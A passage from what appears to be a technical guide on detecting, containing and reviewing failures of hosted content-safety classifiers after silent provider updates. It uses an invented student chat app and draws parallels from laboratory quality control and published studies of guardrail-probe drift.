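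When a manufacturer retrains medical device software on new data, China's regulator treats the update as a major change if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A significant difference is a reasonable trigger for a closer look but would be a poor reason to reject a classifier. Larger test sets make smaller differences detectable, so companies that tested more thoroughly would have to reject more updates.

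The opposite mistake, treating a nonsignificant difference as no difference, is more dangerous. Suppose the new version newly misses 5 of the 50 self-harm messages in the set and newly catches 1. The exact *p*-value is 0.22, so the difference isn't statistically significant. Yet measured recall has fallen from 90% to 82%, and the true figure could be between about 71% and 93%. Fifty messages are too few to rule out a serious loss, so the company should test more before it accepts the version.

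### Comparing categories and languages

The 70 changed messages from the full set might divide like this:

| Category | Harmful messages | Old recall | Newly missed | Newly caught | New recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 250 | 90% | 14 | 6 | 86.8% |
| Threats | 120 | 90% | 8 | 2 | 85.0% |
| Hate | 80 | 90% | 8 | 2 | 82.5% |
| Self-harm | 50 | 90% | 30 | 0 | 30.0% |

Self-harm messages make up a tenth of the set but half of the new misses. Without them, recall would be 85.6%. The self-harm result is clear without a statistical test. The splits in the other three categories are uneven enough to be suspicious but could be due to chance, with exact *p*-values of about 0.11.

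The company should then split the same counts by language. An update that made the classifier worse at Portuguese might cause it to misclassify a few more messages in each category, too few to stand out in any of them. If most of the missed self-harm messages were in Portuguese, the company would know to collect more test messages in that language and could report a specific problem to the provider.

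### What commercial services did in 2020 and 2021

*Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic study of such changes, also found that a single figure could hide how a service had changed. It tested commercial services for speech recognition, sentiment analysis and facial emotion recognition on the same datasets in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but Google's accuracy on one collection of spoken digits changed by more than 20.

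These weren't safety classifiers, and the results are more than five years old, but the kinds of change are still instructive. Amazon's sentiment service improved on three collections of reviews and got worse on a fourth, so a deployer couldn't have predicted the effect on its own content from the average. On Yelp, correctly classified negative reviews rose by 2.7 points as a share of all texts, while correctly classified positive reviews fell by 0.6 points. IBM's speech service lost seven points of accuracy on another digit collection, largely because it had started transcribing "four" as "five".

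Chen and colleagues therefore estimated changes in the whole confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of true and predicted label. Their method, MASA, reduces the number of requests this takes. It divides a labelled dataset by true label and by difficulty, as judged by a cheap model. It tests a couple of items from each group, then keeps choosing the group whose results are most uncertain for its size. Ideally, each group gets requests in proportion to its share of the dataset multiplied by σ, where

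σ² = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each answer

For a classifier that flags a share *p* of a group, σ² is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the chat app's set of harmful messages has 400 obvious ones, of which the classifier flags 99%, and 100 borderline ones, of which it flags 54%. The borderline messages are a fifth of the set, but they should get about 56% of the requests. The company would learn little from sending more requests for the obvious messages.

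For the 12 combinations that had changed, MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer requests than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. In the best case, it needed 1,100 requests instead of 18,500.

The chat app has less to gain from MASA. Its full replay takes only 5,500 requests, and its main expense is labelling, which MASA doesn't reduce because it needs the true labels in advance. MASA also compares the new results with the old totals rather than message by message, so it is useful to a deployer that kept its old confusion matrix but lost the individual scores. A deployer that still has the scores would give up the advantage of pairing each message's old and new results.

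### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

A provider that checks only AUROC before releasing an update can miss a large change in the operating point, as the invented 20-message example showed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) measured how large the change can be in real models.

They used probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to score the user's prompt for harm. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with a newer public version, kept the same probe and threshold, and measured both versions on the same prompts. They did this for 16 updates to models from families such as Mistral, Llama and Qwen. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which makes 18 cases.

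The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed less than that in the other seven. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. These four cases show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | roughly tripled | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
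| OLMo 2, last training step | rose by about 6% | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

A false-positive rate of 15.12% would give the chat app about 15,000 false flags a day, but its reviewers can handle only 2,000 flags in total. The last update is worse for safety because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

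All 18 probes would have passed a check on ranking, although 11 had operating points that a deployer would want to know about. Shire and Kim applied the criteria from Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), under which a probe is stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70. Duan had found that fine-tuning often makes probes stale by these criteria, but none of the 18 was.

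An update meant to make a model safer can disturb a filter more than other updates do. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one version of a Mistral model on general instructions and another on safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general instructions did. They trained each version only once, so another run might give a different ratio.

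How often a threshold fails depends partly on how strict it is. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases with a target of 1%, but in only five with a target of 5%. The update that halved recall still cut the false-positive rate by far more than half at the 5% target. A deployer should therefore measure the rate at its own threshold rather than rely on results for another.

These experiments don't show how often hosted classifiers fail in this way. In each case, Shire and Kim replaced the language model underneath a probe without refitting the probe, whereas a provider normally trains and tests its new classifier as a whole before release. They studied open models with at most 9 billion parameters. They chose the first nine cases, which include eight of the ten large rises, without a rule fixed in advance. Most of those nine cases compare a base model with a version trained to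 follow instructions, and successive releases of a moderation service may well differ less than that. The experiments do show that false positives can rise fifteenfold while AUROC barely changes.

### Estimating the false-positive rate from two numbers

Shire and Kim explained most of the changes with the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones, their two-moment model moves each old score *x* to

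μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold. In the second half of the study, where they had registered their predictions beforehand, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 measurements. That sounds better than it is, since the rate had hardly moved in most of them. Among the 22 where it had moved, the model succeeded in 77.3%. A model that used only the change in the mean succeeded in 40.9% of those, so the spread of the scores matters too.

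This model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces. For practical use, Shire and Kim tested a separate check that uses the means and standard deviations of the scores on stored harmless prompts to estimate the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts. It assumes the scores are normally distributed and calculates the share above the threshold before and after the update.

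For the chat app, the calculation works better with log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), because ordinary scores bunch up near zero. The threshold of 0.50 becomes 0. Suppose the harmless messages have a mean log-odds of −3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.68. The threshold is then 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an estimated false-positive rate of about 1.0% if the log-odds are normally distributed. If an update moves the mean to −3.5 and the standard deviation to 1.85, the threshold is only 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated rate rises to 2.9%. The score of a typical harmless message has gone from 0.020 to 0.029, which nobody would notice by looking at individual messages.

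Shire and Kim's check raised an alarm when the estimated rate had at least doubled or halved. They tried it on 156 combinations of update and model layer (a probe can take its input from any layer) and compared it with other checks:

| Check | Large changes it detected | Smaller changes it correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
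| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The chat app's operator already replays 5,000 harmless messages, so it can count how many reach 0.50, which is simpler than estimating the number and just as good. The estimate may be more useful for a group too small to contain many false positives, such as 200 harmless messages in Portuguese, of which only about two would usually reach the threshold. But it could be well off for such a group if the scores aren't close to a normal distribution.

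### Resetting the threshold

If the scores have moved but the classifier still ranks messages well, the deployer can move its threshold to match. Laboratories make a similar correction when they recalibrate an instrument. Comparing two reagent lots on samples of different concentrations can show whether recalibration is needed, according to CAP Today. Laboratories calibrate with materials of known concentration, often at several levels, which lets them correct the whole scale. A deployer has no messages with a known amount of harm, so it can only choose a new threshold that restores an error rate it can measure.

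Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, using the new scores. In the chat app, the company sorts the new scores of its 5,000 harmless messages from highest to lowest and makes the 50th score the new threshold. If there are no ties, exactly 50 messages, or 1%, reach the threshold.

Whether this repairs the drop in recall from 90% to 80% depends on what happened to the harmless messages. Here are two updates with the same recall at the old threshold, both with losses spread evenly across the categories:

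| | Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.50 | 450 | 90% | 50 | 1.0% |
| Update A | 0.50 | 400 | 80% | 20 | 0.4% |
| Update A after the reset | 0.41 | 446 | 89.2% | 50 | 1.0% |
| Update B | 0.50 | 400 | 80% | 50 | 1.0% |
| Update B with a lower threshold | 0.31 | 440 | 88% | 210 | 4.2% |

Update A lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless messages, and a threshold of 0.41 almost restores the old performance. Update B only lowered the scores of harmful messages. The 50th-highest harmless score is still 0.50, so the reset leaves the threshold unchanged. The company could lower the threshold to 0.31 by hand, but that would send its reviewers almost 4,200 false flags a day.

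Harmless messages alone determine the new threshold, so the reset restores the false-positive rate even if the scores of harmful messages have changed. Recall depends on how many harmful messages still score above the highest-scoring harmless ones. In the first nine cases of Shire and Kim's study, the reset brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For the Mistral update with the fifteenfold rise, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on a second dataset. In the other cases, recall after the reset was close to its old value or higher.

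AUROC showed little of that loss because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and this probe had got worse mainly at strict thresholds. Shire and Kim found that Duan's preferred repair, which maps the new model's internal activity back onto the old model's, preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate well off its target. A deployer has to measure recall and false positives again after either repair.

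### Which messages to use for a reset

A reset needs a lot of harmless messages. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number. To set a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*, with roughly 95% confidence, a company needs about

*n* = 4 / (*r*² × *p*)

Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 messages. The chat app's 5,000 messages give an error of about 28% of the rate, so if the threshold is reset to a measured rate of 1%, the true rate should still be below the 1.5% limit.

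The blocking threshold at 0.80 must be reset separately, and it is harder to set accurately because fewer harmless messages score that high. If the old version blocked 0.2% of harmless messages, only 10 of the 5,000 would determine the new threshold, and the error would be about 63%. Reducing the error to 25% would take 32,000 harmless messages. Until the company has that many, it could send everything above the lower threshold to a reviewer and block nothing automatically.

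Setting the threshold so that the app flags 1% of all traffic requires no labels, but it makes the false-positive rate lower than 1%, because harmful messages have high scores and would be many of those flagged. If the app flagged 1,000 of 100,000 messages and 400 of them were harmful, only 600 would be harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The error grows when abuse increases. Shire and Kim tried a related method, which moved the threshold so that the same share of unlabelled traffic lay above it after the update as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic in the meantime, this method made the filter too lenient. The false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

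The company should also restrict who can edit its stored messages, since tampered reference items can defeat a reset.

### Retesting on sealed messages

A threshold can't be tested on the same messages that were used to set it. In the example of update A, the false-positive rate on the 5,000 harmless messages is 1.0% because the threshold was chosen to produce that rate. The company therefore labels another 5,000 harmless messages from recent traffic and applies its usual rule of rejecting the version if it flags 64 or more.

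To test recall, the company opens its 250 sealed harmful messages. Testing on sealed messages matters most if somebody tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best results, because those results would be partly luck. The company rejects the version if it flags 220 or fewer of the messages. A version with a true recall of exactly 85% would fail this test about 92% of the time. Because the sealed set is small, a version as good as the old one would also fail about 17% of the time.

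Suppose update A, at its new threshold of 0.41, flags 223 of the sealed harmful messages and 54 of the new harmless ones, and so passes both tests. The company records the threshold, the date and, if known, the classifier version, because another silent update could make 0.41 wrong too.

### Correcting single decisions instead

When no threshold works, as with update B, a deployer might try to correct the classifier's individual mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu designed Regime-Conditional Verification for this in August 2026. It uses the small models behind their drift alarm and reverses any verdict with an estimated chance of more than 50% of being wrong under the deployer's own policy.

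The tests covered three classifiers and two datasets. The system caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had let through. The share of safe content it blocked rose by up to 7.0 points in some combinations and fell by up to 5.3 points in others. When an alarm suggests that the traffic has changed, the deployer labels 300 items and retrains the small models. It accepts the repair only if recall has fallen by no more than five points from its earlier value and over-blocking has risen by no more than five. After four failed attempts, the deployer retrains the classifier. Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended with an accepted repair, with a median of 600 labels.

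The acceptance test is weaker than it may seem. With 300 labels, each recall measurement had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. The accepted repair improved recall in only 44 of the 79 episodes. In many of the others, the old version of the small models may already have been good enough.

Customers of a hosted classifier get at most a score, not the internal state that the method needs. Sandoval and Topcu tested a version that used only the score. It caught 9 to 49 percentage points less of the content the classifier had missed than the full method did, depending on the comparison, because a classifier that misses a threat often gives it a confidently low score. They also kept the classifier fixed and changed only the traffic. After a provider's update, the deployer would have to recheck the small models, as with Shire and Kim's probes.

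### A series of small losses

Suppose the company accepted any update whose recall was within five points of the previous version's. Recall could then fall from 90% to 86%, 82% and 78% over three updates, and every update would pass. After the third, the classifier would miss 110 messages a day instead of 50.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* explains it using migraine drugs. One trial may find that drug B is at most a set margin worse than drug A, and a later trial may find the same for drug C compared with drug B. These two trials don't show that drug C is nearly as good as drug A.

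The chat app's limit stays at 85% when the company accepts a new version, which prevents this kind of slide but doesn't remove the risk from repeated testing. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a series of updates to medical software. Performance often deteriorated under simple approval rules, including one that compared every update with the first approved version. Any single test sometimes passes a bad update, and the chance that at least one gets through grows as more are tested. A version exactly at the chat app's recall limit has a 9% chance of passing the company's test. If the provider released ten such versions, the chance that at least one would pass would be 61%.

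Feng and colleagues propose stricter rules that limit the number of bad approvals over the whole series. Those rules are designed for someone who can refuse an update and keep the old version, which a deployer facing silent updates can't do. The company can at least keep testing after it accepts a version. Testing on newly labelled messages for several weeks will expose a classifier that passed by luck, whereas rerunning the same 500 messages would mostly repeat the lucky result.

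### Accept, reset or reject

The company decides in advance how it will respond to each possible comparison result, as it did with its limits. It applies the table below to the whole set, and to each serious category and language using that group's limits. Because the classifier scores each category separately, the company can reset the self-harm threshold without changing the others. If a group has too few messages for a decision, a person reviews its borderline messages while the company labels more.

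| Result of the full replay | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the current threshold, the new version flags at least 436 of 500 harmful messages and at most 63 of 5,000 harmless ones, and every serious category is within its limit | Accept, and store the new scores as the baseline for later replays without changing the limits | 12 harmless messages newly flagged and 2 newly cleared, with recall unchanged |
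| It fails at the current threshold, but passes every limit at another one | Reset the threshold and retest on the sealed harmful messages and newly labelled harmless ones; accept only if it passes both tests | Update A, at a threshold of 0.41 |
| It fails at every threshold, or fails the retest | Reject | Update B |

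## Containing a failed update and reviewing past decisions

When the student chat app's operator rejects update B, the failed classifier is still screening messages. It misses 100 harmful messages a day instead of 50, or about two more every hour. The operator has to confirm the failure, save the evidence, contain the damage, notify the people who need to know, review past decisions and restore normal service, in that order.

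### Confirming the failure and saving the evidence

*Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* recommends that when a control fails, the laboratory first measure a fresh vial of the same material, because evaporation or poor storage may have spoiled the old one. If the fresh vial also fails, staff stop testing patients or stop sending out results.

A script can break or someone can edit a file by mistake, so the company runs its second replay from a backup copy of the reference set on a different machine. At ten requests a second, all 5,500 messages take about nine minutes, so confirmation adds little delay. If self-harm recall collapses, however, the company should send more self-harm messages to reviewers immediately and confirm afterwards, because a false alarm would only waste some of the reviewers' time.

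It then saves the raw replies from both replays, the model names and settings, a copy of the provider's status page, and the times of the alarm and of the last full replay that passed. As far as privacy law allows, it also pauses routine deletion of recent messages and scores, because the review of past decisions will depend on them.

A British case from the pandemic shows how much time an organisation can lose by suspecting the wrong component. In September 2021, NHS Test and Trace, the government's Covid testing programme, resumed sending samples to Immensa's private laboratory in Wolverhampton under a second contract. Staff there had set the wrong threshold for a positive result, so many infected people received negative results. Like the deployer of a safety filter, the programme answered to the public for a threshold that a supplier had set.

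Local health teams reported the first conflicting results on 8 September, when people with positive rapid tests got negative results from the laboratory. The programme's reviews concentrated on the rapid tests for weeks, according to the *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over the programme that October. On 7 October, analysts showed that the conflicting results clustered in certain regions. Other teams then compared the laboratories, and UKHSA suspended Immensa on 12 October. UKHSA first estimated that about 43,000 results were wrongly negative. Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting* gives a later estimate of 39,000, or around 10% of the laboratory's samples.

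The programme already had each laboratory's daily share of positive results, but its reviewers didn't use this data. The chat app's operator can avoid a similar delay by sorting suspicious results by classifier version, region and category from the start.

### What each containment measure costs

Two of the company's five main options are to go back to the old version, if the provider still serves it under a dated name, or to switch to the openly available classifier that the company runs on its own server. At the strict threshold the company uses for monitoring, that classifier flags half of the harmful messages and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Suppose that at a lower threshold, which the company has also tested, it flags 88% of the harmful messages and 1.2% of the harmless ones.

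The company can also run both classifiers, with the second at its strict threshold, and stop a message if either flags it. It can have people review more messages. Or it can suspend a feature, such as private messages between students who aren't contacts. Suppose these make up 10% of all messages but 30% of the harmful ones. The daily figures are:

| Measure | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Total flags to review | Time to take effect |
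|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep update B | 100 | 995 | 1,395 | none |
| Return to the old version | 50 | 995 | 1,445 | minutes, if available |
| Switch to the second classifier | 60 | 1,194 | 1,634 | minutes, if already tested |
| Run both and stop a message if either flags it | 50 | 1,044 | 1,494 | minutes, if already tested |
| Review everything that scores 0.31 or more | 60 | 4,179 | 4,619 | until the company finds more reviewers |
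| Suspend private messages between strangers | 70 | 897, plus 9,850 never sent | 1,177 | minutes |

Returning to the old version is the best choice where the provider allows it, because the company already knows how that version performs. The company should still replay the reference set and check that the scores match the old ones.

Until the company has tested both classifiers together, switching to the second alone is safer than running both. The 60 misses come from a test of the second classifier on its own. The figure of 50 for running both assumes that the second catches half of what the first misses, which may no longer be true after an update. The company can check this within minutes by sending its 500 harmful reference messages to both.

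The reviewers can handle only 2,000 messages a day, which limits how much human review the company can add. If it sent them 4,619, the backlog would grow by 2,619 a day, and by the second morning a flagged message would wait more than a day for a decision. The reviewers have 605 reviews a day to spare. They could use these to read the highest-scoring allowed messages and catch perhaps eight more harmful ones a day, but it would be better to use them on possible self-harm messages.

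Suspending private messages between strangers stops 9,850 harmless messages to block 30 abusive ones that the filter would miss. Some of the abuse will probably move to other parts of the app, and a student may lose a way to ask for help. The suspension is excessive for mild insults, but reasonable if the classifier has stopped recognising threats and the company has no tested fallback.

A fallback is only useful if the company has tested it beforehand. A threshold of 0.50 can mean something quite different on another classifier, as adharbertwork found when trying OpenAI's new model. The company should choose the fallback's thresholds on its own reference set, check every serious category and language, and make sure the server can handle peak-hour traffic. It should also practise switching to the fallback, because the second classifier may use category names that the app's code doesn't recognise.

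A fallback hosted by another provider can also change without notice, so it needs regular replays too. When UKHSA suspended Immensa, it redirected the samples to other laboratories already in its network, and testing remained available around the country. An organisation that has to find and test a replacement during the incident will probably leave the faulty service running in the meantime.

### Notifying the provider and the people affected

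The company should tell its reviewers and the staff responsible for students' welfare as soon as it confirms the failure, since they may already be seeing the consequences. The law or the company's contracts with schools may also set deadlines for notice.

The provider needs the dates, the change in recall by category, and a few invented messages that reproduce the problem, but not the reference set. The company should ask what changed, when it changed and whether the old version is still available, and should contain the failed update without waiting for an answer. Microsoft's reply to Lee in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* didn't say whether Azure's filter had changed. Laboratories also rarely contact their supplier first. In a 2021 survey described in *Internal quality control*, only 4% said they notified the manufacturer immediately after a control failed.

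Next, the company can turn to the people affected, starting with those it can still help. NHS Test and Trace contacted people who could still be infectious and advised them to take another test. For the chat app, a message about suicide sent last night comes before an insult from last week. Among the remaining messages, the company can start with those that the most students read. Dobi and colleagues similarly measure harm at Pinterest by the share of views that went to violating content.

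The company shouldn't send every student a warning that the filter may have failed. Giannoli and colleagues likewise recommend that laboratories work out which results were wrong enough to matter medically, so that they don't recall too many patients.

### The laboratory lookback rule

A laboratory that has fixed its analyser still has to review the results it has already sent out. When a control fails, 42 CFR 493.1282(b)(2) (eCFR) requires the laboratory to evaluate every patient result from the failed run and since the last acceptable run to find out whether the problem affected it. CMS tells inspectors to count this period from the last acceptable external control. If the laboratory finds errors, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires it to promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue corrected reports, and keep copies of the original and corrected reports.

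Laboratories can "evaluate" earlier results without retesting every sample. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* describes a common shortcut in which staff work backwards from the failed control, retesting samples in batches of ten until they reach a batch with no results to correct. That batch roughly marks when the fault began. Practice varied in the 2021 survey, where 33% of laboratories retested all the day's samples, 24% only the abnormal results and 14% only those close to the failed control.

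Batches of ten wouldn't work for the chat app. With update B, about one allowed message in a thousand is harmful, so a batch of ten has a 99% chance of containing none. Staff would nearly always stop after the first batch and conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

### Searching 690,000 messages

Suppose the daily panel didn't detect update B, but the weekly replay did. The previous full replay had passed seven days earlier, and the update came shortly afterwards. In those seven days, the app let through about 690,000 messages, of which 700 were harmful. The old version would have missed 350, so the update caused about 350 extra misses. The company can't tell from reading a harmful message whether the old version would have missed it too, and should act on any it finds.

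If the provider still serves the old version, the company can resend all 690,000 messages to it. This is the closest equivalent to retesting patients' samples with a working method. In the full replay, the new version missed 60 messages that the old one had caught, out of 500. At that rate, the old version would recover about 420 of the week's 700 misses, leaving the 280 that both versions miss. (The extra misses number only 350 because the new version also caught about 70 messages that the old one would have missed.)

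Without the old version, the company has to combine several searches. The figures below assume that the second classifier catches half of the missed messages at every score, and that reading a message takes ten seconds:

| Search | Messages to read | Harmful messages found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the second classifier flags at its strict threshold | 695 | 350 | 2 hours |
| Other messages with stored scores from 0.31 up to 0.50 | 22,400 | 140 | 62 hours |
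| A random sample of the rest | 10,000 | 3 | 28 hours |

Searching with the second classifier is by far the most efficient method, because half of the messages it flags are harmful, compared with only one in 160 in the score band. The company could read the messages in the band in order of self-harm score, starting with the highest.

The random sample finds very few harmful messages, but it is the only one of the three searches that shows how many the others missed. Finding three in 10,000 messages suggests there are about 200 among the remaining 667,000. Because the estimate is based on only three messages, the true number could be from about 40 to 580.

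Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe a way to get a better estimate from the same amount of reading. They group the allowed comments by score, as the company did for its reference set, but the scores come from a separate classifier. They then use a small pilot sample to decide which groups need more labels. In their simulation, this saved up to half of the labelling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people make the final decisions. In their main test, 4.1% of the unfiltered comments were toxic, a far higher share than in the chat app, so the app's saving could be different.

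After 92 hours of reading, the company would have found 493 of the 700 messages. About 207 would remain, mostly ones that both classifiers scored low. Staff would also have read more than 32,000 harmless private messages between students. The company may reasonably decide to stop earlier, but it should do so openly and record the estimated number of harmful messages left.

The chat app's operator may also have deleted some of the messages already. A laboratory that no longer has a usable sample issues a corrected report stating that the result is invalid. The operator can similarly record which days or conversations it couldn't review, and tell the schools concerned.

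### When the filter blocked too much

Wrongly blocked messages are much easier to find, because they are all among the flagged messages. Suppose a different update raises the false-positive rate to 4% and the company contains it after a day. By then the app has flagged 4,430 messages, 3,980 of them harmless. Staff can reread all the flagged messages in about 12 hours.

The company should release each wrongly blocked message or, if it is now out of date, let the sender decide whether to resend it. It should also remove any warnings or suspensions that resulted from the block, because a student whose account stays restricted is still being harmed after the filter is fixed.

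Waiting for students to appeal would miss most of these cases. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that successful appeals give a minimum number of wrong removals, regardless of who appeals. In its example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of the removals. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, which is above the platform's limit of 3%. The true rate could be within the limit only if more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. The platform has to count each reversal in the period when it removed the item, and leave out reversals based on new evidence.

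The argument is purely theoretical, and it establishes only a minimum number of errors. If 200 students appealed successfully after the chat app's bad day, the company would know that at least 200 blocks were wrong, but not that the real number was 3,980. Confirmed user reports likewise give a minimum for missed harm. If students reported one in ten of the 700 misses during the week of update B, the company would have proof of only 70.

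### Testing all the layers together

The company also has to test the product as students use it. The eCFR rules require laboratory controls to cover the complete analytic process. The chat app's process includes its own code, its second classifier and its reviewers. A classifier can pass its replay while the product fails, for example because the emergency settings are still on or tired reviewers are approving threats.

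Suppose the company had been running both classifiers before update B. The first missed 50 harmful messages a day and the second caught half of those, so 25 got through and the product's recall was 95%. After the update, the first misses 100 a day. If the second still caught half of those, 50 would get through and recall would be 90%.

But the 100 misses aren't the same kinds of messages as before. Forty are messages that the old version would also have missed, and the second classifier catches 20 of them. The other 60 are new, and the result depends on how many of those it catches:

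| New misses that the second classifier catches | Harmful messages that get through | Product's recall | Share of the first classifier's misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 60 | 20 | 96% | 80% |
| 30 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 70 | 86% | 30% |
| none | 80 | 84% | 20% |

In every row, the first classifier has a recall of 80% and the second hasn't changed. Yet the product's recall ranges from 96% down to 84%, and 84% is below the company's limit. If the update made the first classifier worse at detecting coded insults, and the second was never good at detecting them, the result will be near the bottom of the table.

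Classifiers from different companies can still fail on the same messages. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independently developed programs fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. The reference set described earlier had 400 obvious harmful messages, of which the classifier missed 1%, and 100 borderline ones, of which it missed 46%. Suppose another company builds a classifier with the same error rates, and the two make independent errors within each group. Each has a recall of 90%, so multiplying their overall miss rates suggests that both would miss 1% of the 500 messages, or 5. The correct calculation is

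400 × 0.01² + 100 × 0.46² ≈ 21

More than four times as many messages get past both, although neither company copied from the other. The overlap may be even worse in practice. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also cites a finding that language models from different vendors agree in most cases where both are wrong.

The company therefore can't work out the product's recall from the recall of each layer. It has to send the reference set through all the layers and count the messages that get past every one. Test accounts can send the messages through the app itself, with some going into the reviewers' ordinary queue, so that the count includes human mistakes. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that measured quality comes out too high when the automated system, the reviewers and the auditors share a misreading of the policy, so someone who didn't train the reviewers should check a sample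 of the labels.

### Returning to service and keeping a record

CMS tells laboratories to find and correct the cause of a failed control before they resume testing patients, and the controls must pass before they release patients' results. In the 2021 survey, however, only 48% of laboratories said they never released patients' results when a control had failed.

A deployer may never learn the reason, because it can't inspect the provider's model. If the provider says it has restored the old version, as OpenAI did in September 2023, the company can at least check that the scores match the stored ones. For any other version, it has to rely on test results. The company ends the emergency measures when it can answer yes to all of these questions:

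- Has the version passed the full replay on two different days, overall and in every serious category and language?
- Has it passed on the sealed messages, at the thresholds the app will use?
- Does the whole product meet the same limits with the emergency measures switched off?
- Is the fallback ready for immediate use if the problem comes back?
- Has the person who approves thresholds signed the decision?

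If nobody knows what caused the failure, it could return, so the company should run the full replay every day for the next month. The daily replays add 5.5% to its traffic. If no version passes, the fallback becomes the main classifier, and the company needs to validate it fully and find another fallback.

The urgent part of the review of past decisions should be finished before normal service resumes. The rest can wait, but it needs an owner and a deadline because it is easy to abandon once the filter works again. Neither Lee nor Microsoft's moderator mentioned reviewing the messages that Azure's filter had let through before LG changed its settings.

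The incident record should allow someone who wasn't there to reconstruct what happened. It includes:

- the saved evidence, and the times at which the change began, the alarm went off and containment took effect
- each containment measure, with its expected and actual effect on misses, false flags and reviewers
- messages to and from the provider, schools and students
- every corrected decision alongside the original
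- the searches of past messages, what they found and the estimated number of misses left
- the test results and signature that ended the emergency measures

*National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, a Croatian guideline, advises laboratories to record every withdrawn report and track the number as a measure of quality. The chat app's operator can track its corrected decisions in the same way, along with how long each incident took to contain. In Immensa's case, 40 days passed between the first samples under the second contract and the suspension. The eCFR rules also require laboratories to review whether their corrections worked, revise their procedures to prevent a recurrence and discuss the review with staff. After update B, the company would start by asking why its daily panel detected nothing for a week, and add messages of the kind it had missed to the panel.

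## Shared testing across deployers and change control by providers

Every check described so far depends on the student chat app's own labels. If its staff all misread their policy in the same way, or if some kind of abuse is missing from the reference set, a classifier could pass every replay and still fail to protect students. Other companies use the same classifier, and one of them may have noticed a change days earlier. Laboratories compare their results with each other's for similar reasons.

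### How proficiency testing works

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends portions of the same samples to many laboratories without telling them what concentration to expect. Each laboratory measures the samples, returns its results and gets a report that compares them with a target value. The review *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* (2011) says these schemes had begun by about 1950, after laboratories got different results from the same sample. Many countries now require participation for accreditation.

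Laboratories are supposed to handle the samples as routine work, at various times of day and with different staff. They shouldn't average several attempts or wait to test until just after recalibrating the instrument, because the result would then reflect their best work rather than what patients normally get. In one Dutch scheme, laboratories measure 12 samples at two-week intervals and get the same 12 again in the second half of the year, which also tests their consistency.

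Setting the target value is the difficult part. Ideally it comes from a highly accurate reference method, but this works only if the samples are commutable, and about half of the samples researchers have examined were not. Organisers therefore usually sort laboratories into peer groups that use the same manufacturer's instruments and reagents, and use each group's average or median as its target.

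Laboratories have good reason to ignore differences between peer groups, as vitamin D results from a 2009 American survey show. The averages of four peer groups ranged from 51 to 120 ng/mL on a processed sample, but only from 24 to 30 ng/mL on fresh-frozen serum. The group with the highest average on the processed sample had the lowest on the serum.

A laboratory can compare itself with a peer group to learn whether it uses a product as other customers do. *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* warned that this comparison may not reveal a manufacturer's mistake that affects all of them, and this happened in Australia within five years of the warning.

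### Two errors in a gentamicin test

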